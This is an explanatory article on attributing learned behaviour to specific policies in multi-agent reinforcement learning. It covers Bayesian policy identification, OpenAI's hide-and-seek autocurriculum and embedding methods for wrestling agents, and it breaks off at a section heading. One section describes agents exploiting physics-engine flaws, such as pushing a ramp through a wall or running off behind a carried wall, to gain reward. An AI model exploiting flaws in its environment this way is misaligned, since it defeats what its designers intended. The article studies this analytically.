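# Attributing learned behaviour to specific policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

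## What it means to attribute behaviour to a policy

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that training is designed to increase over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each available action based on what the agent has observed so far. In most recent systems the policy is a neural network, so the rule is encoded in a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read like an ordinary program. To find out why an agent behaved as it did, researchers have to work backwards from its behaviour or run experiments on the network.

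In a simulated game of hide-and-seek like the one OpenAI researchers built in 2019, two hiders and two seekers move around an arena with walls, boxes and a ramp. Seekers can push the ramp against a wall and climb over, and any agent can lock an object so that the other team cannot move it. Suppose that in a recording of one game, the ramp is locked in a far corner when the seekers begin their search, and they never reach the hiders.

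When a hider locks a ramp and the seekers lose, attributing the behaviour can involve four questions. The first is which policy chose the hider's actions. The second is which strategy the hider was following, which could be a defence against ramps or a habit of locking whatever stood nearby. The third is whose actions caused the seekers to lose. The fourth is what in training produced the behaviour, which could be the reward, the opponents that the policy met, or something else.

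A strategy is a recognisable pattern of play that an observer names. Many policies can produce the same strategy, so a researcher cannot tell from the label "ramp defence" which network was running. The word "strategy" also has different meanings in different fields. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists it as the game theory term for what reinforcement learning calls a policy.

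Identifying what caused an outcome means comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. The textbook illustrates the difficulty with rock-paper-scissors. An agent plays rock twice, winning one point against scissors and losing one against paper. Averaging the rewards for its own action gives rock a value of zero, which hides that the opponent's choice determined each result. To separate the agents' contributions, one has to compare joint actions and ask what reward would have followed if the other agent had acted differently. Some methods replace the agent's action with a "default" one, though it is often unclear what the default should be. Others, such as Shapley values, average an agent's contribution over many possible teams. The question about training requires a different comparison, between earlier and later versions of a policy or between training runs that differ in one respect.

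Only the question of which policy acted has a standard formula for its answer. It needs a few definitions first.

### The game and its record

The usual model of an episode is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. A transition function gives the probability of the next state from the current state and the actions of all agents, and another distribution gives the starting state. At every step the agents choose their actions, the game moves to a new state, and each agent receives its reward. The game is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and actions.

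In the plain version of the game, every agent sees the whole state. A hider behind a wall can't, so hide-and-seek needs the partially observable version, in which an observation function gives each agent its own incomplete and perhaps noisy view. The agent's policy then depends on the history of its observations, though in practice an agent seldom keeps that history in full. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an internal state that the agent updates after each action and observation and then passes to its policy. This internal state is the agent's memory. It matters for attribution because two hiders with identical weights and an identical view of the ramp may act differently if they saw different things ten seconds earlier.

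The joint policy is the set of all agents' policies in an episode, taken together. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states or observations and actions. If the agents choose independently, each step of a trajectory contributes four factors to its probability:

πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) × π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h₋ᵢ) × T(s′ | s, a) × O(o′ | a, s′)

Here πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that agent i's policy gives to the action the agent took, given its observation history hᵢ. The second factor is the corresponding probability for all the other agents, T is the transition function from state s to the next state s′, and O is the probability of the new observations o′. The probability of the whole trajectory is the product of these factors over all steps, times the probability of the starting state and the first observations.

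Independence is a weaker condition than it sounds, since the product still holds when agents respond to each other through what they have observed. The product fails when something outside their observed histories links their choices, such as a single controller that picks a whole team's actions at once. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes that researchers have built methods that model entire robot soccer teams for this reason.

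### Copies, checkpoints and populations

A recording of four agents may involve fewer than four policies. Much of the field trains agents by self-play, in which a policy plays with or against copies or earlier versions of itself. Some authors also use the term when agents run the same learning algorithm but each has its own policy. In their textbook, Albrecht and colleagues call the first "policy self-play" and the second "algorithm self-play". A statement that agents were trained "by self-play" is therefore not enough to establish how many policies there were.

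Policy self-play comes in several forms. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) call it "naive" self-play when every agent runs the newest version of the policy, so that each update changes all of them at once. Alternatively, some agents can run older versions saved as checkpoints, which are copies of a policy's weights at one moment of training. Hernandez and colleagues call the store of saved policies a menagerie. One rule determines which policies enter and leave it, and another determines which of them play in the next episode. They report that when a team was trained for the video game Dota 2, 80% of games used the newest policy on both sides and 20% set it against past versions.

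A population is a set of distinct policies that train together. Researchers often compare its members in a table of win rates for each pairing. The table shows which policies beat which, but not how they play.

Parameter sharing is the use of one set of network weights by several agents. The number of weights stays the same however many agents there are, and every agent's experience trains the same network. But the agents also all have the same policy, and some tasks need different ones. The textbook gives the example of two agents that must reach two different landmarks. The best joint policy sends one agent to each landmark, which agents sharing a single policy cannot learn to do. A common remedy is to add each agent's index number to its observations, so that the network can learn to treat the agents differently. In theory this allows distinct behaviour, but according to the textbook,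 the network may lack the capacity in practice to represent several strategies.

Agents that share weights can still act differently at the same time. One hider may lock the ramp while its teammate drags a box to a doorway, because they stand in different places and have different observations. A difference in behaviour is therefore poor evidence that two agents have different policies.

### Working back from actions to a policy

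Policy identification means inferring from behaviour which of several policies produced it. For example, a researcher might have the trajectory of the hider that locked the ramp and a dozen checkpoints as candidate policies. Each candidate k has a prior probability P(k), which is the probability that it produced the trajectory, judged before anyone looks at the actions. By Bayes' rule, a candidate's posterior probability given the trajectory is its prior times the probability of the trajectory under that candidate, divided by the sum of these products over all candidates.

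At first sight this requires the probability of everything in the recording, including the physics of the arena and the choices of the seekers. Most of it drops out. If the candidates are rival explanations of one hider's actions, only the factor πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) differs between them. The transition term T gives the chance that the ramp slides to a certain spot when an agent pushes it there, and that chance is the same whichever network did the pushing. The observation terms do not change either. Nor do the terms for the other agents, as long as the researcher holds their policies fixed across all the candidates: the seekers respond to what they have seen of the hider, and what they saw is already in the record. Every one of these factors appears in the numerator and in each part of the denominator, and so cancels. What remains is

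P(k | record) ∝ P(k) × πₖ(a₀ | h₀) × πₖ(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₖ(aₜ | hₜ)

where ∝ means "proportional to", a₀ to aₜ are the hider's recorded actions, and h₀ to hₜ are its observations up to each of those moments. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, call this the product posterior and describe it as the standard form in the literature on agents that reason about each other. The cancellation is a great convenience, since the transition probabilities of a complex environment are usually unknown.

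For a candidate with memory, the researcher feeds it the hider's recorded observations and actions in order, lets it build up its own internal state, and notes the probability it gives each recorded action. This requires the hider's own observations, which a bird's-eye video may not contain. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* points out that decisions based on private observations make the modelling task much harder. Without those observations, the researcher must average over what the hider might have seen, and the observation terms no longer cancel. If the candidates are whole teams, the other agents' terms don't cancel either, because each hypothesis changes several policies at once.

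In a simple example, policy A locks an available ramp with probability 0.8 and policy B with probability 0.5. In the recording, the hider has five independent chances to lock a ramp and takes all five. The probability of this is 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, under A and 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, under B. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is about 10.5. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of A is 10.5 / 11.5, or about 91%.

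If A were a rare policy, with a prior of 1%, the same five locks would raise its probability to 9.6%, and B would remain the much better guess. The table adds other records.

| Ramps locked | Likelihood ratio, A to B | Posterior for A, prior 50% | Posterior for A, prior 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 2.6 | 72% | 2.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 10.5 | 91% | 9.6% |
| 8 of 10 | 6.9 | 87% | 6.5% |
| 10 of 10 | 110 | 99% | 53% |

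Policy A locks the ramp at four out of five chances on average, but a record of four locks in five is weaker evidence for A than a record of five out of five. A short recording of ordinary play may therefore reveal little about which policy produced it. Each chance counted must also be a separate decision. If the game logs the "lock" action in thirty consecutive frames while the hider holds one ramp in place, the record contains close to one decision, because a hider that has begun to lock will almost certainly carry on under either policy. Multiplying the probabilities of the actions accounts for this if each probability is conditioned on the preceding history. A researcher who counts frames and multiplies 0.8 by itself thirty times will be more confident than the record justifies.

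The prior needs as much care as the likelihood, and in self-play the training set-up can supply it. If the label for one side is missing in a game from the Dota 2 regime, the prior follows from the rule for choosing opponents, with 80% on the newest policy and the remaining 20% spread over the older versions. If the recording's origin is unknown, the researcher has to guess the prior, and the last column of the table shows how much the result depends on that guess.

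### Where the calculation fails

The simplest failure occurs when the agents run the same weights. Every likelihood ratio is then exactly one, so the posterior equals the prior however many actions are observed. Under full parameter sharing there is only one policy, and any difference between the two hiders must lie in their observations, memories or roles (positions in the game, such as hider or seeker). If the input includes an index number, one can treat "the shared network with index 1" and "the shared network with index 2" as two candidates and perhaps tell them apart, but the result identifies an input to the network, not a second set of learned weights.

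A more misleading failure occurs when the true policy is not on the list. The posterior probabilities always add up to one, so the behaviour is attributed to the least bad candidate even if all of them are wrong. Suppose the hider was running a policy C, which locks every ramp it can, and the researcher considers only A and B. After twenty locks in twenty chances, the likelihood ratio of A to B exceeds 12,000, and from even priors the posterior for A is above 99.99%, even though the hider was running C. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* lists this among the weaknesses of the approach, since beliefs over a fixed set of candidates cannot express that the set itself is wrong.

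The remedy is to check separately whether the winning candidate fits the record at all. Policy A would lock all twenty ramps only about 1.2% of the time, which should make the researcher suspicious. Albrecht and colleagues (2015) develop an automated statistical test of this kind, which compares a hypothesised behaviour with the observed actions during the interaction. A poor fit shows that the list of candidates is incomplete, but not what to add to it.

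The same problem arises if the policy changes partway through. The 2015 paper considers an agent that switches at random between two behaviours, one that always takes action A and one that always takes action B. Once both actions have occurred, each candidate has assigned probability zero to an observed action, so the posterior is undefined. Adding the action probabilities instead of multiplying them handles this case but fails in simpler ones. For example, if an agent always takes action A and the rival candidate chooses between A and B at random, the sum settles at two thirds for the true behaviour, whereas the product would converge on it. Recordings made during training are therefore best split wherever the weights changed.

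The last failure can occur even with a complete list and fixed policies. Two different policies are observationally equivalent if they produce the same behaviour in every recorded situation and differ only in situations that were not recorded. This equivalence depends on the record, so a longer or more varied record can reveal a difference between the policies.

Albrecht and colleagues give an example in their textbook that uses ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The opponent runs one of two policies. "Coop" always cooperates, while "Grim" cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. Against a player who always cooperates, the two policies behave identically, so an observer who starts with a 50:50 prior over them is still at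 50:50 after all ten rounds. If the player defects once before the last round, the opponent's next move shows which policy it is running.

More data of the same kind would not help identify the policy, and neither would accurate prediction. The 2015 paper proves that if the true behaviour is fixed and has a positive prior, the product posterior eventually predicts future play correctly, but it also shows that this does not establish which candidate is true. In its example, both candidates cooperate as long as the other player does. After a defection, each may switch to defecting permanently, one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If the first defection triggers this switch at once, the posterior for the second candidate rises from an even prior to 83%. It then stays there, because both candidates defect in every later round. The observer now predicts each move perfectly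 but still has a one in six chance of naming the wrong policy.

Going further requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input, an action, a co-player or the training, made to see how behaviour changes. Defecting against Coop or Grim is one example. Economists' deviation tests for collusion follow the same logic by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching how its rivals react. Inside a game, such a test can lower the tester's own payoff. Suppose a player who plans ahead thinks Coop and Grim are equally likely. Defecting throughout earns a total of 0 against Coop but −27 against Grim, an average of −13.5, whereas cooperating until the final round earns an expected −9. The player will therefore cooperate until the final round, and won't learn which policy it faces in time to use the information.

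A researcher with the saved checkpoints and a simulator can place each candidate policy in front of an unlocked ramp as often as she likes, with the seekers near or far, and compare the action probabilities directly. The hard part is finding the situations where the policies differ, because there are far more possible situations than anyone can try, and two policies may differ in one that nobody thought to set up.

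## Six hide-and-seek strategies from one shared network

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams over several hundred million games of hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. Each team kept putting the other into situations that the researchers had not planned. The agents went through six strategies in turn, most of them a response to what the other team had just learned. The strategies are easy to recognise in the recordings, but it is harder to say which policy learned each one, because a single network controlled every agent on both teams.

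### The rules

A game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers, in an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms. The arena contains two ramps and three to nine boxes, some of them elongated. Agents can move, grab and drag the nearest object, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 40%, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move, but the hiders can run away or rearrange the objects.

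At each later step, every hider receives a reward of +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. All agents also lose reward if they stray too far outside the play area. Agents receive no reward for touching a box or a ramp, so using one increases their reward only if it changes who can see whom.

Each agent sees only what is in front of it and in its line of sight, and it acts on those observations and its own memory. The researchers trained the network with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected. During training, a second network estimated the expected reward using information about the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agents, but it played no part in choosing actions.

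### From chasing to surf defence

At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts by dragging boxes together or against the walls and locking them in place before the seekers could move. Chasing did not work against a closed fort, so the seekers needed another way in.

About 75 million games later, the seekers began to push ramps against the forts and climb over. Within roughly another 10 million games, the hiders learned to spend part of the preparation phase moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Only the hiders could unlock those ramps, so the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool, and the researchers expected the sequence to end there.

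A seeker can still climb a locked ramp. After about 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the arena to the fort. This strategy, which the researchers named box surfing, made every loose box a threat, including those the hiders had no use for. By about 458 million games, the hiders had learned surf defence, locking the spare boxes before they built the fort.

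Baker and colleagues attribute the sequence to an autocurriculum, a term Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind proposed earlier in 2019. A curriculum in machine learning is a series of training tasks of increasing difficulty. In an autocurriculum, each agent's progress makes the task harder for its opponents, so nobody has to design the series.

The main results come from three training runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. Three runs is a small number, but enough to make it unlikely that the sequence of strategies was a fluke of one run. The order of the stages does not prove that each strategy caused the next. Box surfing involves more steps than climbing a ramp, so it might have appeared late because it is harder to find. One could test this by freezing the hiders at a checkpoint where they build forts but leave the ramps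 alone. If the seekers then trained for another 400 million games and never surfed, the hiders' locking of the ramps would be the better explanation for box surfing.

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) offers some indirect evidence from a smaller version of the game, with one room, two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Four stages appeared, ending with ramp defence. They probably ended there because the hiders need the only box to block the door, which leaves the seeker no box to ride.

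The same paper shows how much the training method affects when a strategy appears. Its algorithm, SACL, often restarts the game from positions where the agents have most to learn, for example with the hiders already inside the room during the fort-building stage. Agents trained with SACL went through all four stages with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed.

The original episode counts are also rough. Ramp defence appears at about 110 million games in the description of the stages, but at 132.3 million in a passage on the effect of scale. Batch size, the amount of experience used for each update of the weights, also matters. OpenAI reports that runs with batch sizes of 8,000 and 16,000 never reached ramp defence in the number of games allowed, while runs with larger batches did.

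### One network in two roles

In all the reported runs, the hiders and seekers shared one set of weights. Each agent's observations include its team, so the network can behave differently in the two roles, much as an index number can distinguish teammates that share weights. "The hider policy" is therefore the shared network when it receives a hider's observations. Fort building and ramp climbing were both learned by this one network.

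Sharing a network also makes it harder to explain how the strategies were learned. Both teams' experience updates the same weights, so whatever the network learns about ramps as a seeker is available to it as a hider. This might explain why ramp defence followed ramp use so quickly. The hiders could already drag and lock boxes, though, so doing the same to a ramp may have been just a small step, and the sequence of stages fits both explanations.

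Baker and colleagues also trained agents that each had their own weights. They report that these agents still reached all six stages but needed more experience to do so. Shared weights are therefore not necessary for any of the strategies. The result also strengthens the case that the game and the opponents produce the sequence.

The paper describes this control in one sentence, without figures, so it is unclear how many such runs there were or how much slower they were. The delay has at least two possible causes. In a three-against-three game, a separate network learns from one agent instead of six, and it also loses any benefit from playing both roles. Training one network per team would help to separate these causes, because each network would still learn from several agents but would play only one role. In its general form, SACL keeps a separate policy for each side. That suggests the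 first four stages do not depend on playing both roles, though the study measured training speed and did not compare degrees of sharing.

The control also doesn't show whether the separate networks specialised. Two hiders with their own weights might both have learned to build forts, or one might have learned to build while the other learned to stay out of the way. An observer would label the team's behaviour the same in either case. To test for specialisation, one could put each network in the other's starting position, or pair it with a copy of itself, and see whether the hiders still build a fort.

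Even with shared weights, a researcher can find out which side's change mattered by playing different checkpoints against each other. Suppose the hiders' reward falls between 90 million and 105 million games of training. Playing the older checkpoint as the hiders against the newer one as the seekers would show whether the seekers' new behaviour is enough to cause the fall. Swapping the roles would show whether the hiders had become worse. OpenAI released some of its checkpoints, and other researchers have used them to test whether an algorithm can sort recordings by strategy without labels.

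### What each measure can detect

The published reward curves rise and fall as one team overtakes the other. Since one team's gain is the other's loss, the hiders' reward may rise because they are playing better or because the seekers are playing worse. If both teams improve equally, the curve stays flat, as it would if neither were learning. Baker and colleagues give this as their reason for not relying on reward.

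"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" also discusses Elo and TrueSkill, rating systems that estimate a player's strength from match results. A rating can show that a new checkpoint beats older ones, but not whether it wins by using a new strategy or by getting better at an old one. For example, seekers that reached an open doorway sooner could have the same rating as seekers that had begun to climb ramps.

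Statistics about objects reflect the behaviour more directly. The researchers recorded the furthest any box or ramp moved and how many of each the agents had locked, for both the preparation phase and the whole game. Each stage after chasing should change at least one of these numbers, but other behaviour could change the same number.

| Stage | Expected change in the statistics | Other behaviour with the same effect |
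|---|---|---|
| Fort building | More boxes moved and locked during preparation | Locking boxes in places where they block nothing |
| Ramp use | More ramp movement after preparation | Pushing ramps around without climbing them |
| Ramp defence | More ramps locked during preparation | Locking ramps right next to the fort |
| Box surfing | More box movement after preparation | Dragging boxes along the ground |
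| Surf defence | More boxes locked during preparation | Building a larger fort |

One of these ambiguities, which OpenAI notes, is that the distance moved does not show the direction. The researchers also trained agents by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. These agents moved objects too, but in a seemingly undirected way, so a high figure for box movement is not evidence that agents built a fort.

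A video resolves most of the ambiguities in the table, because a viewer can see whether a seeker climbed the ramp or only bumped into it. The names of the six stages also come from people describing what they saw. A video shows that the network can produce a strategy, but gives little evidence of how often it does so, especially if someone picked the game because it was a clear example. The videos and statistics are more convincing together, since the videos show what the behaviour looks like and the statistics show roughly when it became common.

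The researchers' last method was to give the network new tasks. They designed five, with the same actions and kinds of object as in hide-and-seek:

- counting objects that move out of view
- locking a box and returning to the starting point
- locking several boxes in a set order
- placing boxes on marked sites
- building a shelter around a cylinder

They continued training the hide-and-seek network on each task. For comparison, they also trained two other networks on the same tasks, one with no previous training and one previously trained by count-based exploration.

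The hide-and-seek network learned faster and finished with a higher reward than both baselines on three of the five tasks: lock and return, ordered locking, and marked sites. It did slightly worse than the count-based network at counting. In shelter building, the task most like fort building, it reached the same final reward as the untrained network but took slightly longer.

The shelter result is surprising for a network that had built forts in millions of games. OpenAI says the network had the skill to move objects precisely into a shelter but could not reuse it in other contexts with only a little further training. It suspects that the network's skills are entangled in the weights, so training cannot easily adjust one without disturbing others. A simpler possible explanation is that the new task lacked the cue for building a shelter. In hide-and-seek the agent encloses itself before an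 opponent arrives, while the new task has no opponent and requires a shelter around something else. The tests also measure how quickly a network learns a task, which is only loosely related to what it could do before. They are therefore better evidence of how general the skill is than of whether the network had it.

### Dividing the work among hiders

Hiders in a team seemed to divide the work of building. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. On average, each hider in a team of two therefore locked about 63% as many boxes as a lone hider, and each hider in a team of three about 45% as many. This drop does not necessarily mean poor teamwork, since a fort needs a limited number of boxes and some arenas have only three.

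Hiders with the same weights can still act differently, so this division of work does not require distinct policies. An agent grabs the nearest object, and two hiders that start in different places will often be nearest to different boxes. They may split the work without either taking account of the other.

Real coordination would mean that a hider changes its behaviour because of what its teammate does. One could test this by removing the teammate from a hider's observations while leaving it in the arena. If the pair then dragged the same box in opposite directions, or left a gap that they usually close, the hiders had been responding to each other. If nothing changed, their positions alone would explain how they divide the work. The box counts cannot distinguish these cases, nor can they measure how much each hider contributed to staying hidden, which is a problem of dividing credit within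 a team.

The strategies do not require teamwork. Training also reached all six stages, including the forts and defences, in a variant with one hider and one seeker.

### Box surfing as tool use and as exploitation

Baker and colleagues present the six stages as evidence of tool use, and box surfing is the most elaborate use of objects among them. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include box surfing in a collection of cases where AI systems exploited flaws in their environments, and describe it as exploiting a bug in the physics simulator.

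"Bug in the physics simulator" is not quite accurate, because the oddity comes from how the designers let agents move. A person standing on a crate cannot make it slide by holding on and pulling, because the force that pulls the crate forward pushes the person back. In the simulation, the movement action applies a force to the agent whether or not it is touching the ground, so if the agent is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. The simulator computes this correctly from its rules.

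Another trick from the same experiment fits that description better. Some hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The trick depended on how the physics engine, MuJoCo, handles contact between objects. In an early version of the arena, which had no outer boundary, hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers then added outer walls and a penalty for leaving the play area.

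Surfing can be both tool use and exploitation. The seeker fetches a box, takes it to a ramp and rides it to a place it could not otherwise reach. Fetching the box brings no reward by itself and makes sense only as preparation for the later steps, which is a good reason to call the behaviour tool use. Whether it is also exploitation depends on what the designers intended, and they did not intend agents to propel a box while standing on it. Ramp climbing was closer to what they had in mind, but training gave the network no information about which uses of an object they would approve of.

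For attribution, it is more useful to ask which features of training the behaviour depends on. A researcher could change the movement action so that it works only on the ground. The trained seekers could then no longer ride boxes, which would confirm that surfing depends on the original rule. It would be more informative to retrain under the new rule from a checkpoint where the hiders already lock the ramps. If the seekers found another way to use a box against the fort, the locked ramps would explain why they needed a new strategy, and the original movement rule would explain only why that strategy was surfing.

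### Later versions of the experiment

Many of these controls require retraining the agents, which used to take a lot of computing time. The researchers reported that reaching ramp defence took 31.7 billion time steps. Shacklett et al. (2023) rebuilt the environment in Madrona, a game engine that runs thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics card. On a desktop computer, it simulated 1.9 million steps per second, compared with about 6,900 for OpenAI's code. At those rates, 31.7 billion steps would take under five hours instead of 53 days, not counting the time to run and train the network. However, the two versions use different physics code, and box surfing depends on fine details of movement and grip, so the faster version would not necessarily reproduce it.

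Behaviour given the same label can have different origins. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) describes a looser attempt, which trained flying agents in an arena without ramps and used one learning algorithm for the hiders and another for the seekers. It reports chasing and fort building, but the hiders earned a reward for closing a door or window and practised on four levels of increasing difficulty. In a comparison run without the levels, the hiders only ran away. The forts may look like OpenAI's, but the designers rewarded them directly, so they are weak evidence that competition alone leads agents to build.

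Kamal and colleagues also claim that their agents learned much faster, with shelters appearing after 2.3 million steps instead of 25 million. The original figure was 25 million episodes, or about 6 billion steps at 240 steps per episode. Even with the units corrected, the comparison would mean little because the two studies used different games and rewards.

*AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with an agent built on a pretrained foundation model. One hider prepares the arena, then hands over to one seeker. Both see only images from their own viewpoint and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, the hider and seeker each review their attempts and add notes to their own "playbook", a collection of short files that they receive in the next round. By the fourth round, hiders were making shelters out of panels, and by the tenth, seekers had learned to use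 a ramp to get over walls. The comparison with the 2019 stages covers only these two milestones.

The lessons from play are easier to locate in this design than in OpenAI's network because they are stored in human-readable files, with one collection for hiding and another for seeking. A researcher could delete the file on ramps, replay the same arenas and see whether the seeker still climbs. If it did, the strategy would probably have come from the pretrained model, which had learned about ramps and walls before the first game and may have been trained on descriptions of the 2019 experiment. *AgentGarten* warns against judging relative efficiency by comparing its few rounds with OpenAI's millions of episodes, because the 2019 network started from random weights and had to learn everything.

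## Identifying 25 wrestling policies from their matches

To use Bayes' rule on a recording, a researcher must run each candidate policy to find the probability it gives to each action. Sometimes she has only old recordings of the candidates, each labelled with the name of the agent that was acting. *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for this situation and tests it on 25 policies for a wrestling game. Each wrestler has its own policy, so the agent's name also identifies the policy. A neural network learns to turn each episode into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that episodes by the same agent have similar embeddings. The researcher can then compare the embedding of a new recording with those of the labelled ones to see which agent's are nearest.

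Grover and colleagues call the method unsupervised because nobody has to describe or annotate the behaviour. But it requires knowing which episodes come from the same agent, which is a good deal of information. Sorting recordings without any labels is harder.

### From an episode to an embedding

The encoder is the network that produces the embedding. It converts the agent's observation and action at each time step into a list of 100 numbers. The embedding of an episode is the average of these lists over all time steps.

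Another network then imitates the agent by predicting its actions in one episode from its observations in that episode and the embedding of a different episode. Training adjusts both networks to make the recorded actions more probable. If the embedding and observations came from the same episode, the embedding could improve the predictions by storing details of that match. All the agents share one imitation network, so it can learn which agent to imitate only from the embedding.

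Imitation does not directly require different agents to have different embeddings. For that, Grover and colleagues add a triplet loss, which compares three episodes. The reference episode has embedding r, another episode by the same agent has embedding p (for "positive"), and an episode by a different agent has embedding q (the "negative"). The loss is

d = 1 / (1 + exp(‖r − q‖ − ‖r − p‖))²

where ‖r − q‖ is the distance between r and q. If the two distances are equal, the loss is 0.25. If the other agent's episode is at distance 3 and the same agent's at distance 1, the loss falls to about 0.014, and with the distances swapped it rises to 0.78. Lowering the loss therefore moves an agent's episodes together and pushes those of other agents away.

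The combined objective, which training maximises, is

(1/N) Σᵢ E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, e*) − λ Σⱼ d(e₊, e₋, e*) ]

The outer sum runs over the N agents, and E is an average over randomly drawn episodes. For each agent i, e* is the reference episode and e₊ is another episode by the same agent. The logarithm is the imitation term, where π(aₜ | oₜ, e*) is the probability that the imitation network gives to action aₜ in episode e₊, given the observation oₜ and the embedding of e*. The inner sum runs over every other agent j, and e₋ is an episode by that agent. The triplet loss, d, has a minus sign because a lower loss is better. The number λ sets how much identification counts relative to imitation, and the researchers chose it from four values between 0.01 and 0.5 by testing each on matches held out of training. They also trained some encoders with only the imitation term and others with only the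 identification term.

### Matches in RoboSumo

RoboSumo is a simulated game in which two robots wrestle, with a draw if neither has won after 500 time steps. All the robots in this experiment had four legs, so body type could not be used to identify a wrestler. At each step a wrestler observes 120 numbers giving the positions and velocities of its own body parts and the positions of its opponent's. It then acts by applying eight torques, or turning forces, to its joints. The researchers trained some of the 25 policies by self-play and others in pairs, then recorded ten episodes for each of the 300 possible pairings, or 3,000 episodes in total.

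Grover and colleagues tested the encoder in two ways. One tested it on unseen pairings of wrestlers. They trained the encoder on about 60% of the pairings and tested it on half of the rest, using the other half to tune the method. Every wrestler appeared in the training data, but not in the combinations used for testing. They call this weak generalisation.

The test on unseen agents, called strong generalisation, used matches among 15 wrestlers to train the encoder and matches among five others to test it, with the remaining five for tuning. This test is closer to what a researcher needs if new policies keep appearing and she does not want to retrain the encoder for each one.

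### Measuring the separation

The measure of success is the intra-inter cluster ratio, which is the average distance between embeddings of the same agent divided by the average distance between embeddings of different agents. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with agent A's two episodes at 0 and 2 and agent B's at 4 and 6. The formula compares each of A's episodes with itself and with the other, which gives distances of 0, 2, 2 and 0 that average 1. B's distances also average 1. The distances between A and B are 4, 6, 2 and 4, which average 4, so the ratio is 0.25.

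A ratio of about 1 means that an agent's episodes are no closer to each other than to other agents' episodes, and lower is better. Comparing each episode with itself gives a distance of zero, which lowers the ratio. In the example, leaving out these zeros would double the ratio to 0.5, but with 40 episodes per agent, as in the test on unseen wrestlers, including them lowers it by only 2.5%.

The table gives the published ratios for RoboSumo and for ParticleWorld, a cooperative game between a speaker and a listener.

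| Training objective | RoboSumo, unseen pairings | RoboSumo, unseen agents | ParticleWorld, unseen pairings | ParticleWorld, unseen agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Identification only | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

In RoboSumo, the combined objective did best, and imitation alone separated the wrestlers better than identification alone. Grover and colleagues found this surprising, since identification is the objective that trains for separation. Imitation's margin over identification is only 0.01 for unseen pairings, and the published ratios have no error bars. The margin is larger for unseen agents, but that result comes from five wrestlers.

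One possible explanation is that the triplet loss depends on the difference between two distances, while the cluster ratio depends on their ratio. An episode at distance 10 from its own agent's reference and 14 from another agent's has the same loss as one at distances 1 and 5, although the ratios are 0.71 and 0.2. Once the difference is large enough, the loss is close to zero and training does little to tighten the clusters further. Imitation may also make the encoder represent how a wrestler responds to its situation, which carries over to new wrestlers, whereas identification can rely on any quirk that distinguishes the wrestlers in training.

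With the combined objective, unseen wrestlers were apparently no harder to separate than unseen pairings (ratios of 0.21 and 0.22). However, the two ratios come from different sets of wrestlers, and any encoder would score well on a group of five that happened to fight very differently from one another.

### Listeners that behave alike

In ParticleWorld, only the speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target, and only the listener can move to it. The speaker sends a short binary message, and both receive a reward that depends on how close the listener gets to the target. The researchers made 28 different speakers by blocking one or two of the seven bits in each speaker's message. They trained each listener with two of these speakers, so the listeners learned to interpret different sets of messages, and the encoder had to tell the listeners apart.

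The separation was much weaker than in RoboSumo, especially for listeners absent from the encoder's training, where the ratios ranged from 0.82 to 0.86. Identification alone gave the best results in both tests, so the RoboSumo finding about imitation does not always hold.

Grover and colleagues point to the small number of partners each listener had as an explanation for the overlap. For the test on unseen pairings, they removed one of each listener's two speakers from the training data, so the encoder saw each listener with only one partner. The task may also contribute. Two listeners that understand their messages will both head for the landmark, and their movements need not reveal how they interpreted those messages. A single listener's episodes also differ because the target changes, which increases the distance within each cluster. Computing the ratio separately for each target would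 show how much of the overlap comes from these changes.

### A low ratio is not an accuracy

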